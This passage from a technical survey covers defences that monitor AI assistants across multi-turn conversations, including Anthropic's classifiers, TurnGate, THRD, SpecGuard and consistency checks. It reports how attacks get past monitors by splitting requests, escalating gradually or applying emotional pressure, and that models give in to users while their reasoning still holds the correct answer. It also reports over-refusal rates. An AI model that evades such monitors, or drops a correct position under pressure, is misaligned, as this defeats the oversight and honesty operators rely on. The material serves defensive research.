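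The three newer systems all read the reply in context, so their results can be pooled, and the evidence then looks stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. Reading the whole exchange probably helps, but the data can't show how much, or whether the final system is any stronger than the two before it.

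The comparison is also weakened because the systems guarded different models. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters far more than the model it guards. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the grading criteria for practice questions, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The grading criteria should have helped the attackers, but lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged some.

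No one found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. This is encouraging, but attacks that answered all eight questions were also rare against the older system, with only four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries made against the final system would be expected to yield about one such attack, and would have roughly a one in three chance of yielding none. Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak of the cascade, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

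None of these tests measured slow persuasion. The participants wanted a reusable method for extracting weapons information, and many of the known attacks rely on technical disguise rather than rapport or false claims about the past. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This could also have excluded a patient attacker who rarely triggered a classifier. The results are good evidence about attacks on weapons questions, but they give little reason to expect the same protection for an operator's refund policy or against emotional manipulation.

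### How many honest users does it stop?

The final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a trial where its verdicts didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of production queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the earlier generation's 0.38%.

That comparison overstates the drop in refusals. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the 2025 study measured across a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said then that the increase wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues set up their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The final system's large gain is in cost. It refuses about a third fewer queries than their version of the older system, and slightly more than the two systems that came between them.

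The 0.05% also includes any correct flags on users who were asking for help with a weapon, so the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless queries that month. Biologists and chemists are much more likely to be wrongly flagged than people who use Claude for recipes.

A company can also choose a stricter setting. Anthropic gave its later model Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its other models, so the classifiers deliberately block more requests that are probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that soon after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic has since fixed that case, but it suggests that the 0.05% figure applies only to one model at one setting.

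### What happened once the classifiers were in use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives some evidence from the real product. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers that had become public since it introduced the upgraded version in May 2025. More than 100 people a month were trying to find one for rewards of up to $45,000. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic admits that fixing these took longer than it had hoped. Anthropic also says that government testers in the United States and Britain examined several versions of the classifiers before release.

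Attackers can still get forbidden answers when no universal jailbreak is publicly known, as Cisco's test on biological weapons showed. An attack can work on one question and fail on others. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, though it concedes that it can't be confident of this.

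The same report describes a form of splitting in which someone asks only about topics that seem harmless and combines the answers afterwards. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to work because of how it designed the classifiers, but it gives no measurements.

Some users are also allowed to bypass the classifiers. A large life sciences company can exempt up to 10,000 of its users, and a few hundred other people have exemptions, as do users of a product for US government staff with security clearance. These exemptions spare many honest scientists from false positives, but an attacker could steal an exempt account.

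A more embarrassing gap came to light in August 2026, when a setting intended for internal use was found to have switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the records of what they would have blocked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 that didn't, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Making a classifier more accurate doesn't help with conversations it never reads, and Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that faults in the surrounding software can defeat safeguards as effectively as a jailbreak.

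### A cheap second look after the reply

Mistakes are more acceptable in a monitor that runs after the reply, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. In its February report, Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on this kind of review because it could rarely act on the results. By June it was running a new version on a large part of Claude's traffic.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the software adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports the type of possible harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute, for much the same reason that probes do. The model has already processed the conversation and only has to read one more instruction and write a few words.

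On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is twenty times the share of traffic that the real-time system flagged. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation.

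The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. A user who has convinced Claude that a request is legitimate may also have misled its assessment of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, but this doesn't show how well it detects successful manipulation of Claude itself. A test could measure that by comparing the assessments of conversations in which Claude gave way with the assessments of those in which it refused.

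An attacker can also divide the work among many conversations, so that no single one contains enough to judge. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a trial of a service for businesses that looks for patterns across requests. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the conversations stay in the customer's storage and that the customer's security staff read the ones the system flags. This protects the customer's privacy, but it moves part of the monitoring work from Anthropic's computers to the customer's employees.

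## At which turn should a monitor step in?

Designers must still decide when a monitor that reads the whole conversation should step in. In the refund example, the customer mentions a manager's approval in the third turn. If the monitor ends the chat there, it stops the fraud but also turns away every customer who really did speak to a manager. If it reacts only after the fifth turn, the shop has already paid. The best time to step in is after the assistant writes its fifth reply but before the shop's software acts on it, because the earlier replies gave the customer nothing of value.

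Choosing when to step in is harder when the harm comes from information, because each reply may reveal part of it. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can ask the same opening questions, so a monitor that blocks those questions denies the student ordinary teaching. But if it waits until the poisoner has the last piece of information they need, stepping in achieves almost nothing.

### Finding the reply that completes the harm

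Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning lists for 2026, present a monitor called TurnGate that looks for this moment. At each turn the assistant drafts a reply, and TurnGate reads the draft together with everything before it. It then either passes the draft to the user or puts a refusal in its place. The turn at which it should block is:

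t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is the conversation up to and including the draft at turn t, and g is a harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if the information in x_t would allow a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. So t* is the earliest turn at which delivering the draft would give the user enough information to achieve g. If no turn meets the condition, as in honest conversations and failed attacks, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block.

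The draft matters, as it does in an exchange classifier, because the same question can lead to a vague answer or a detailed one. Two users could send identical messages and reach t* at different turns, or one might never reach it. A monitor that reads only the users' messages can't distinguish these cases.

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset to train TurnGate on conversations with t* marked. They started from 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful goal, an attack program asked a commercial model a series of innocent-looking questions, exploring several continuations at each step and backtracking when the model refused. After every reply, an evaluator checked whether the conversation contained enough to achieve the goal, and the first turn at which it did became t*. The harmless goals involve much the same technical vocabulary,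 and the program pursued them through similar series of questions, so that TurnGate couldn't succeed merely by reacting to jargon. The program generated 20 conversations per goal, or 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones in total.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Shen and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning, in which it gains points for passing harmless replies and for blocking exactly at t*. It loses points for blocking an honest user, letting the decisive reply through or blocking an attack too early, although the penalty for an early block can be smaller the closer the block is to t*. The size of each penalty is a product decision. A company that fears one missed attack more than a hundred annoyed customers would set the penalties differently than a shop would.

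### How often TurnGate picks the right turn

Shen and colleagues compared TurnGate with other monitors on conversations about goals that it hadn't met in training. These are five of their results:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at t* | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a ready-made classifier | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
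| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything including the draft | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without t* | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

The version of Qwen3-4B trained without the decisive turn (t*) marked learned only whether each conversation was harmful as a whole. It missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them too early and also blocked 39.1% of the harmless conversations. This is good evidence that marking the decisive turn helps a monitor wait. The evidence that reading the draft helps is weaker. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks with the draft than without it, but the two monitors also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the draft.

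Reinforcement learning cut the share of attacks that TurnGate missed from 37.9% to 17.7%. About two thirds of that improvement came from blocks before t*, the right turn to step in, and the rest from blocks at t* itself. An early block still stops an attack, so this tradeoff is reasonable as long as TurnGate doesn't block many more harmless conversations. The share of harmless conversations it blocked rose only from 16.0% to 16.6%.

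That is still one harmless conversation in six. The abstract of *One Turn Too Late* calls over-refusal low, which is fair compared with some of the other monitors, but this rate would be unacceptable in a shop's chat assistant. The harmless test conversations deliberately resemble attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

Shen and colleagues also ran the attack program live against TurnGate and let it change its approach whenever TurnGate blocked it. With five attempts per goal, the program succeeded for 26% of goals. With 25 attempts, it succeeded for just under 68%, compared with about 77% against a monitor that infers the user's intention. If each batch of five attempts had been independent, five batches would have succeeded against TurnGate for about 78% of goals (1 − 0.74^5). The lower observed rate suggests that some goals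 were hard to reach however often the program tried. Even so, a monitor like this needs to be combined with a limit on attempts.

TurnGate's performance also depends heavily on the subjects it was trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 11.8% of chemistry attacks but 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks. A version trained only on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations. Within their own subjects, the two versions blocked only 2.6% and 7.1% of harmless conversations, much less than the combined version. An operator with one well-defined risk may therefore do better with a monitor trained for that risk. The attacks all involve collecting information piece by piece, so the results are little evidence of how well TurnGate would detect attacks that use flattery or false claims about earlier turns.

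### Adding up suspicion from turn to turn

A more familiar approach gives each turn a risk score and combines the scores. The method of combining them can change the decision completely. The conversations and scores below are invented. A running total adds up every score, and a maximum keeps only the highest. A decaying total halves the previous total before adding the new score:

D_t = s_t + 0.5 × D_(t−1)

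| Conversation | Scores, turns 1 to 6 | Running total, limit 12 | Maximum, limit 7 | Decaying total, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that escalates slowly | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Blocks at turn 5 | Never blocks | Blocks at turn 5 |
| Attack in separate pieces | 5, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5 | Blocks at turn 6 | Never blocks | Never blocks |
| Honest talk on a mildly sensitive subject | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Blocks at turn 6 | Never blocks | Never blocks |
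| Honest talk with one alarming phrase | 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Never blocks | Blocks at turn 2 | Never blocks |

The running total catches both attacks, but it eventually blocks anyone who talks long enough about a mildly sensitive subject, such as a nurse who asks proper questions about medicines all afternoon. The maximum avoids this problem, but it misses both attacks and blocks an honest user for one phrase. The decaying total handles slow escalation and both honest users correctly. With a steady score of 2, it approaches 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 and never rises above it. But it misses the divided attack because the scores from the earlier pieces decay before the last one arrives. Different limits would change some of these results, but a total that decays quickly enough to spare the nurse will also miss some attacks.

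*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used 2,400 conversations to compare reading the whole conversation at once with flagging it if any single turn looked malicious. With Google's ShieldGemma classifier, the any-turn rule appears to have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, since each additional turn gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

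Ma and colleagues use a more elaborate score in THRD, their defence from June 2026. It needs no training because it gives a language model written instructions for three separate checks:

1. The model rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5.
2. It reads the conversation history for signs such as role-play, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that build towards a harmful goal, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.
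3. It judges whether the assistant's previous reply may have helped the user towards harm.

The software then combines the results:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) × H

R is the rating of the current message, and H is the combined weight of the verdicts on the history and the replies, which is zero if both are favourable. A penalty is added if the score hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns. The assistant answers normally at scores up to 2, answers under extra safety instructions between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5.

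Suppose H is 2, an invented value, and no penalty applies. A message rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the assistant refuses. Without the suspicious history, it would score 3 and get a careful answer. A message rated 1 scores 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so even a bland request gets a careful answer after a suspicious history. This suits the refund example, in which the decisive message is the blandest of the five.

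The multiplier that Ma and colleagues call a decay depends on the current message, not on time. It reduces the weight of the history when that message is dangerous enough by itself to justify stepping in. Suspicion from earlier turns therefore counts most when the current message is harmless, and it disappears only if the check that rereads the conversation returns a different verdict.

With THRD, attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time, depending on the attack program, the model and the set of requests. All three checks evidently contribute. In one of the harder tests, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1% without the history check, to 25.4% without the rating of the current message, and to 17.1% without the check on replies. Changing the formula mattered much less, as seven versions all kept the rate below 2%. But Ma and colleagues compared the formulas only against the attack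 program that simple turn-by-turn defences had already mostly stopped, so a harder attack might show larger differences.

THRD first refused at the second turn in 56% of attacks on one model and 62% on the other, and nearly always by the third. Ma and colleagues didn't mark the turn at which each conversation became dangerous, so nobody can tell how many of these refusals came sooner than necessary.

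Acting early means deciding with less evidence. *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) describes a detector that did worse when it received only the first three turns of a conversation. Its precision was 64%, meaning that more than a third of its alarms were false. The exact figure deserves little weight, because precision rose to 75% when the researchers also reworded the messages, which should have made the task harder.

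After its first refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. Without this lock, the attack success rate in the test above would have been 5.2% instead of 1.6%. The lock contributes far less than any of the three checks, and it blocks legitimate requests from users the system has misjudged. If THRD wrongly suspected a customer over a refund, it would also refuse to tell them when the shop opens. Ma and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for general-purpose products and suggest a way to lift the lock in uncertain cases.

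### Rules that name the turns behind an alarm

An operator can learn little from a score of 4 about what went wrong. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with ten written rules. Its software searches messages and replies for words and text patterns in English and Chinese, then uses the matches to record which of 15 possible facts are present. Examples are that the user has stated a harmful goal, that the user wants the assistant to continue, and that the reply gives step-by-step detail. The rules forbid certain combinations of these facts. Four rules apply to a single turn and six to two consecutive turns.

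Li and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of them is:

F(U_h ∧ X(U_c ∧ Q_A))

F means "at some turn", X means "in the next turn" and ∧ means "and". U_h means the user is pursuing a harmful goal, U_c means the user asks the assistant to continue with earlier material, and Q_A means the reply gives substantial, detailed help without refusing. The rule matches if a user states a harmful goal and, in the next turn, asks the assistant to continue and gets detailed help.

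Each rule runs as a program with two or three states. For the rule above, the program waits until a user states a harmful goal, then moves to a half-matched state. If the next turn completes the pattern, the program raises an alarm. Otherwise it goes back to waiting, unless the user states a harmful goal again. All ten rules require the assistant to have given some help, so a suspicious request that the assistant refuses doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.

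Each alarm lists the rule that matched, the turns involved and the words that supported each fact. The ten rules concern harmful content, but a shop could write its own in the same style. For example, a rule might match when a customer claims a manager's approval, the order record contains none and the assistant then grants a refund. Staff would see that the alarm was based on turns three and five, and they could call the branch to check.

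Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three collections. It caught 98.4% of the harmful conversations in a Chinese collection, 96.9% in an English one and 90.7% in a second English one made up of attacks by a single program. The false positive rates were 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6%, respectively. Four existing guard models judged each turn separately and flagged a conversation if any turn looked unsafe. They caught between 5.6% and 62.7% of the harmful conversations, and their false positive rates were mostly lower than SpecGuard's, between 0.2% and 7.6%.

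The six rules that connect two turns caught only 25 additional harmful conversations in the Chinese collection, 172 in the first English one and 184 in the second, or between about 1% and 11% of the harmful conversations in each. The single-turn rules caught most of the rest by comparing a message with the reply to it. Most of these attacks therefore seem to have become fairly explicit at some point, and gentle persuasion that never becomes explicit would be a harder test.

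Li and colleagues also checked whether the explanations matched the decisions. They generated 5,000 random sequences of facts, and software reproduced all 1,652 rule matches from the recorded evidence. This shows that the stated reason for an alarm is the real one. It doesn't show that the word lists captured the meaning of the conversation correctly, so a traceable alarm can still be wrong. Word lists can also miss unusual phrasing, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers avoid them. Their tests used fixed conversations and no attacker who adapted to SpecGuard.

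### A verdict on the whole sequence

Hand-written rules cover only patterns that somebody thought of. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler trained a detector to learn the patterns from examples.

The detector has two levels. A language model first reads each message separately and condenses it into a summary of 768 numbers. A smaller model then reads the summaries in order, with a label for who wrote each message, and can look back at individual words for more detail. The smaller model estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and in the main test the detector raised an alarm when this reached 50%.

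Reading the messages separately saves a lot of computing. The detector accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. A standard model reading them as one text would compare every token with every other, which takes 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. Comparing tokens only within each message takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second level adds some work, but much less than reading the messages separately saves.

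Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. It missed about 460 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 230 of the 8,182 safe conversations. A smaller share of its alarms would be correct in a real product, where attacks make up far less than the 42% of conversations they did in this test.

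Claude Opus 4.7, the comparison model, caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe conversations, about twice the detector's 2.8%. But the detector had trained on many examples of the same kinds of attack, and Hu and colleagues used software to generate more than half of the test's jailbreaks. Although they removed conversations that overlapped with the training data, the detector would probably do worse on entirely unfamiliar attacks.

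The detector caught only 75.6% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms when its second level was replaced with a simple average of the message summaries, which gives a decisive message the same weight as a greeting.

The test didn't measure whether the detector can choose the right turn. The detector received each conversation without the assistant's final reply and gave a single verdict. Hu and colleagues describe how it could update its probability as each message arrives and raise an alarm the first time that probability exceeds the limit, but they report no test of this. Until someone tests it, the detector looks better suited to finding suspicious conversations for review than to interrupting them.

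### What an operator gets from each design

The four teams used different conversations and counted success differently, so their percentages don't produce a ranking. The practical differences are easier to compare.

| | TurnGate | THRD | SpecGuard | Hu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to keep | The full conversation | The full conversation and earlier verdicts | Facts for each turn, with supporting text | The latest 24 messages, shortened if long |
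| What it gives the operator | Pass or block | A score and three component judgements | The rule, the turns and the words that matched | A probability |
| Added time per turn | "Negligible", with no figure | 15 to 22 seconds | About 14 milliseconds | No figure |

THRD's delay was measured on a single consumer graphics card, and better hardware would shorten it. THRD spends most of that time rereading the history, so the delay would probably grow with the conversation. In a live chat, 15 seconds before or after every reply is a long wait for all the users who aren't attacking anything. SpecGuard's delay averages 14 milliseconds over a large batch on an ordinary processor, which a user wouldn't notice.

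These times don't include another delay in TurnGate and SpecGuard's live mode. Both must hold back each reply until the assistant has finished it, so the user can't read it as it is written. Anthropic's exchange classifiers avoid this delay by scoring a reply while the assistant writes it.

The designs also differ in how they handle an innocent change of topic. Suppose the customer gives up on the refund and asks which kettle is quietest. TurnGate should let the answer through, since it doesn't further a harmful goal, but in the tests a block ended the conversation, so a customer it had already blocked couldn't ask. THRD would still give the earlier suspicion full weight, and after a refusal it wouldn't answer at all. SpecGuard drops a half-matched rule if the next turn doesn't complete it, and it connects a request to an older goal only if that goal is still active and concerns the same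 kind of harm. When SpecGuard reviews a finished conversation, an alarm stands whatever comes afterwards. In live use it doesn't record the withheld reply, so the operator can let the customer continue. Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations that change topic in their test, but didn't report those results separately.

Monitors can also miss more as a transcript grows, as Kramár and colleagues found with probes trained on short texts. Li and colleagues saw no such decline in SpecGuard, but their longest group included conversations with as few as five turns. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, so at the fifteenth turn it could not compare a customer's claim with what the assistant said in the second.

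## Can an assistant check its own consistency across turns?

The monitors in the previous section estimate how suspicious a conversation has become. A consistency check has the narrower purpose of catching the assistant when it changes its position without a good reason. In the refund example, the assistant refuses at the second turn and pays at the fifth, although neither the order date nor the rule has changed.

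### How long models hold a correct position

Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is known as sycophancy. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency when the user keeps arguing. A second language model played a sincerely mistaken user. For up to 25 turns, it read the assistant's latest reply and wrote a new one-sentence objection, choosing from 24 tactics. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual claim, and the other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. A judge model recorded a collapse only when the assistant asserted the claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice.

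| Model | False claims: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the rate for false claims includes two to eight questions that it got wrong in its first reply, before any pressure. With 100 questions of each kind, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

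Short tests miss much of the problem, and scripted tests miss some of it. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns, but it did so in a fifth of the conversations by turn 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false claims by turn 5 when it faced four fixed objections, compared with 50% in the full test, which used an adaptive user.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the models did better on stereotypes because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a stubborn user. If so, users can probably talk a model out of a shop's refund rule more easily than out of a ban the developer trained into it, because the shop's rule appears only in the system prompt.

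The assistant's position weakened most often in turns that used an emotional appeal (44.3%), compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement and 20.0% for faulty logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so some of that gap may come from when in the conversation it used emotional appeals. These rates show how often an assistant gives ground to a persistent user, not how often attacks succeed, because the simulated user had instructions not to manipulate and never asked for anything forbidden.

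An assistant often gives in while its written reasoning still contains the right answer. In one *SPINE* conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, then at turn 12 accepted the user's claim that the lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning at that turn described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the examined cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and type of question.

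Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found much the same with test questions that have a known answer. After a model's first answer, they pushed back for eight rounds with tactics such as doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, but gave no new evidence. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the open model Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct answer 12.0% of the time with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. Cisco similarly found that reasoning roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok. But in about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer with reasoning on, its reasoning had still reached the right one.

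A model can abandon a correct answer even when the user objects without offering an alternative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared this kind of pushback with a stated wrong opinion, using questions that three small models had shown they could answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pushback without an alternative 38.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for a single wrong opinion. Mistral-7B gave way to such pushback 10.7% of the time and Gemma-2-9B only 0.8%, so this weakness varies widely between models. All three gave way more often when the user repeated the wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

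### Four checks

If an assistant can reason correctly and still give in, the result of a check has to bind the reply. The software around the assistant should therefore run the checks and withhold a reply that fails. Four checks seem useful:

1. The fresh-request check asks whether the assistant would grant the current request as a first message. The software writes the request as one plain sentence, then adds the system prompt and any facts it can confirm from its own records. It leaves out the rest of the conversation. A separate call to the model decides whether to grant the request, and the software withholds the assistant's reply if the answer is no.
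2. The new-facts check applies when a user repeats a request that the assistant has refused. The software keeps a note of the refusal, the rule and the facts behind it, and the model lists what has arrived since. A confirmed fact that the rule depends on reopens the decision. A claim that would matter if it were true goes to someone, or some database, that can confirm it. Repetition, flattery, disappointment and new arguments about the same facts leave the refusal in place.
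3. The transcript check applies when a user describes an earlier turn. The software searches the stored conversation and gives the assistant the relevant passage, or a note that no such passage exists. It has to search the original messages, because a summary may already contain the user's version of events.
4. The rule reminder puts the governing rule back in front of the assistant every few turns, and always before an action that is hard to undo.

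The new-facts check has to distinguish facts from arguments. The simulated user in *SPINE* had to make a new argument every turn, so a check for anything new would have reopened the question 24 times.

In the refund conversation, with a reminder every second turn after the first, the checks would find the following:

| Turn | What the customer writes | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises the shop, gives the order date, asks about returns | Nothing to catch |
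| 2 | Explains that their mother was in hospital | New facts: the rule has no exception for illness, so the refusal stands |
| 3 | Reports a manager's approval by phone | New facts: an approval would matter, so the software looks for one in the order record and finds none. The reminder repeats that only recorded approvals count |
| 4 | Claims that the assistant promised a refund | Transcript: the assistant made no such promise |
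| 5 | Asks for the money | Fresh request: the order is 45 days old and has no recorded approval, so the software withholds the refund. The reminder repeats the rule |

The new-facts check catches the third turn, the transcript check catches the fourth, and the fresh-request check catches the fifth. The reminder doesn't catch anything by itself, but it appears just before the assistant's first concession and again just before the payment.

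The fresh-request check would fail here if the model received only the customer's last message. A polite request for a refund to the original card doesn't include the age of the order, so the model might well approve it. The software has to add the order date. The payment software could enforce this rule more reliably, so the check is more useful for rules that need some judgement.

An honest customer can still lose out. If the manager approved the refund but forgot to record it, the checks will treat the claim as unconfirmed until someone calls the branch. The assistant should offer to have someone call. It can also sympathize freely about the customer's mother. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, separates acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A consistency check should do the same, flagging the concession at turn three but not the sympathy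 at turn two.

### Asking again without the user's wording

Published trials have mostly tested methods similar to these checks rather than the checks themselves. The method closest to the fresh-request check is backtranslation, which *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed as a defense against single-message jailbreaks. The assistant drafts a reply, and a second model, given only that draft, infers the request it answers, choosing the most harmful possibility if several fit. The software then sends the inferred request to the assistant. If the assistant refuses it, the software refuses the original request too. The user's flattery, story or claimed role can affect this second decision only by influencing the draft.

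Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests, using models that are now old. The defence lowered the success rate of an attack program that could adapt to it. The rate fell from 64% to 24% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 36% to 6% on Llama-2-13B and from 92% to 44% on Vicuna-13B, a model with little safety training. For requests reworded to be persuasive, the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 92% to 30%. The scoring favoured the defence, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply the maximum harm rating of 10.

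In the same study, asking the assistant whether its own reply was harmful left the success rate of the persuasive requests at 70%. An assistant is apparently better at refusing a plainly worded request than at recognizing harm in an answer it has just written. This is the best available argument for the fresh-request check, although the tests used only single messages and one old model.

The main danger to honest users is that the second model infers a harmful request from a harmless reply, causing the software to refuse for no reason. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating how likely the assistant would be to write the draft reply in response to the inferred request. If the likelihood is too low, the software ignores the inferred request and delivers the draft. They report little loss of quality on 80 harmless prompts, but those came from a general test of answer quality, so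 the result is weak evidence about sensitive questions. For every reply that isn't already a refusal, the method also has to generate the inferred request and the assistant's response to it, though the software can stop the response once it is clear whether the assistant is refusing.

Backtranslation would work badly for the kettle refund without changes. The second model would see a draft confirming a refund and infer only that somebody wanted one. Backtranslation is also unlikely to help against the disguised replies that defeated Anthropic's output classifier, because a request guessed from a harmless-looking reply will usually be harmless too.

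Li, Krishnan and Padman tried a different repair: when the model's reasoning and final answer disagreed, they had the model rewrite the answer to match the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, this did harm in 56% of the cases where it was applied and corrected the answer in 13%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. The disagreement was a good sign that something had gone wrong, but after several rounds of pressure the reasoning contained both the user's wrong answer and the right one, and the model often chose the wrong one when rewriting. A consistency check should probably not ask the assistant to correct itself within the same conversation. The fresh-request check avoids this problem by leaving the conversation out, provided the user's claims aren't included among the supposedly confirmed facts.

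### What reminders achieve and what they cost

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed an older method, the rule reminder, in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. It surrounds the user's request with instructions to behave responsibly. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) describes placing one reminder at the start of the system prompt and another straight after the request. The method needs no training and adds only a few words to each turn.

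*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to conversations and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B against seven multi-turn attack programs. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 44.0%. The reminders worked best against gradual escalation, where one program's success rate fell from 74.2% to 25.8%. A program that plans a chain of questions and revises it after each failure still succeeded 70.8% of the time, down from 98.3%.

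This made the assistant much less helpful to honest users. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, the average share that got a full answer fell from 93.0% to 61.1%, and the rest got a partial answer or none.

The trouble may come partly from how general these reminders are. An instruction to be responsible doesn't identify a rule, and a small model may react by avoiding anything that sounds sensitive. A reminder that refunds end after 30 days gives the assistant no reason to refuse a question about opening hours. Specific reminders should therefore cause fewer refusals of harmless questions, but this is a guess. No published trial seems to have tested a specific rule or the best interval between reminders.

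### Checking the direction of a conversation

A conversation can also drift without any clear contradiction between two turns. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow a tool from robotics for this. A barrier function tells a robot's controller whether the machine is still in a region from which it can stay safe. Their version does this for a conversation, using a list of numbers called the state, which a small network updates at each turn:

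x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k)

Here u_k represents the user's message at turn k, x_(k−1) is the state before that message and x_k is the state after it. A second network estimates how a judge would rate the coming reply, on a scale with several safe ratings and an unsafe one. From this the system computes:

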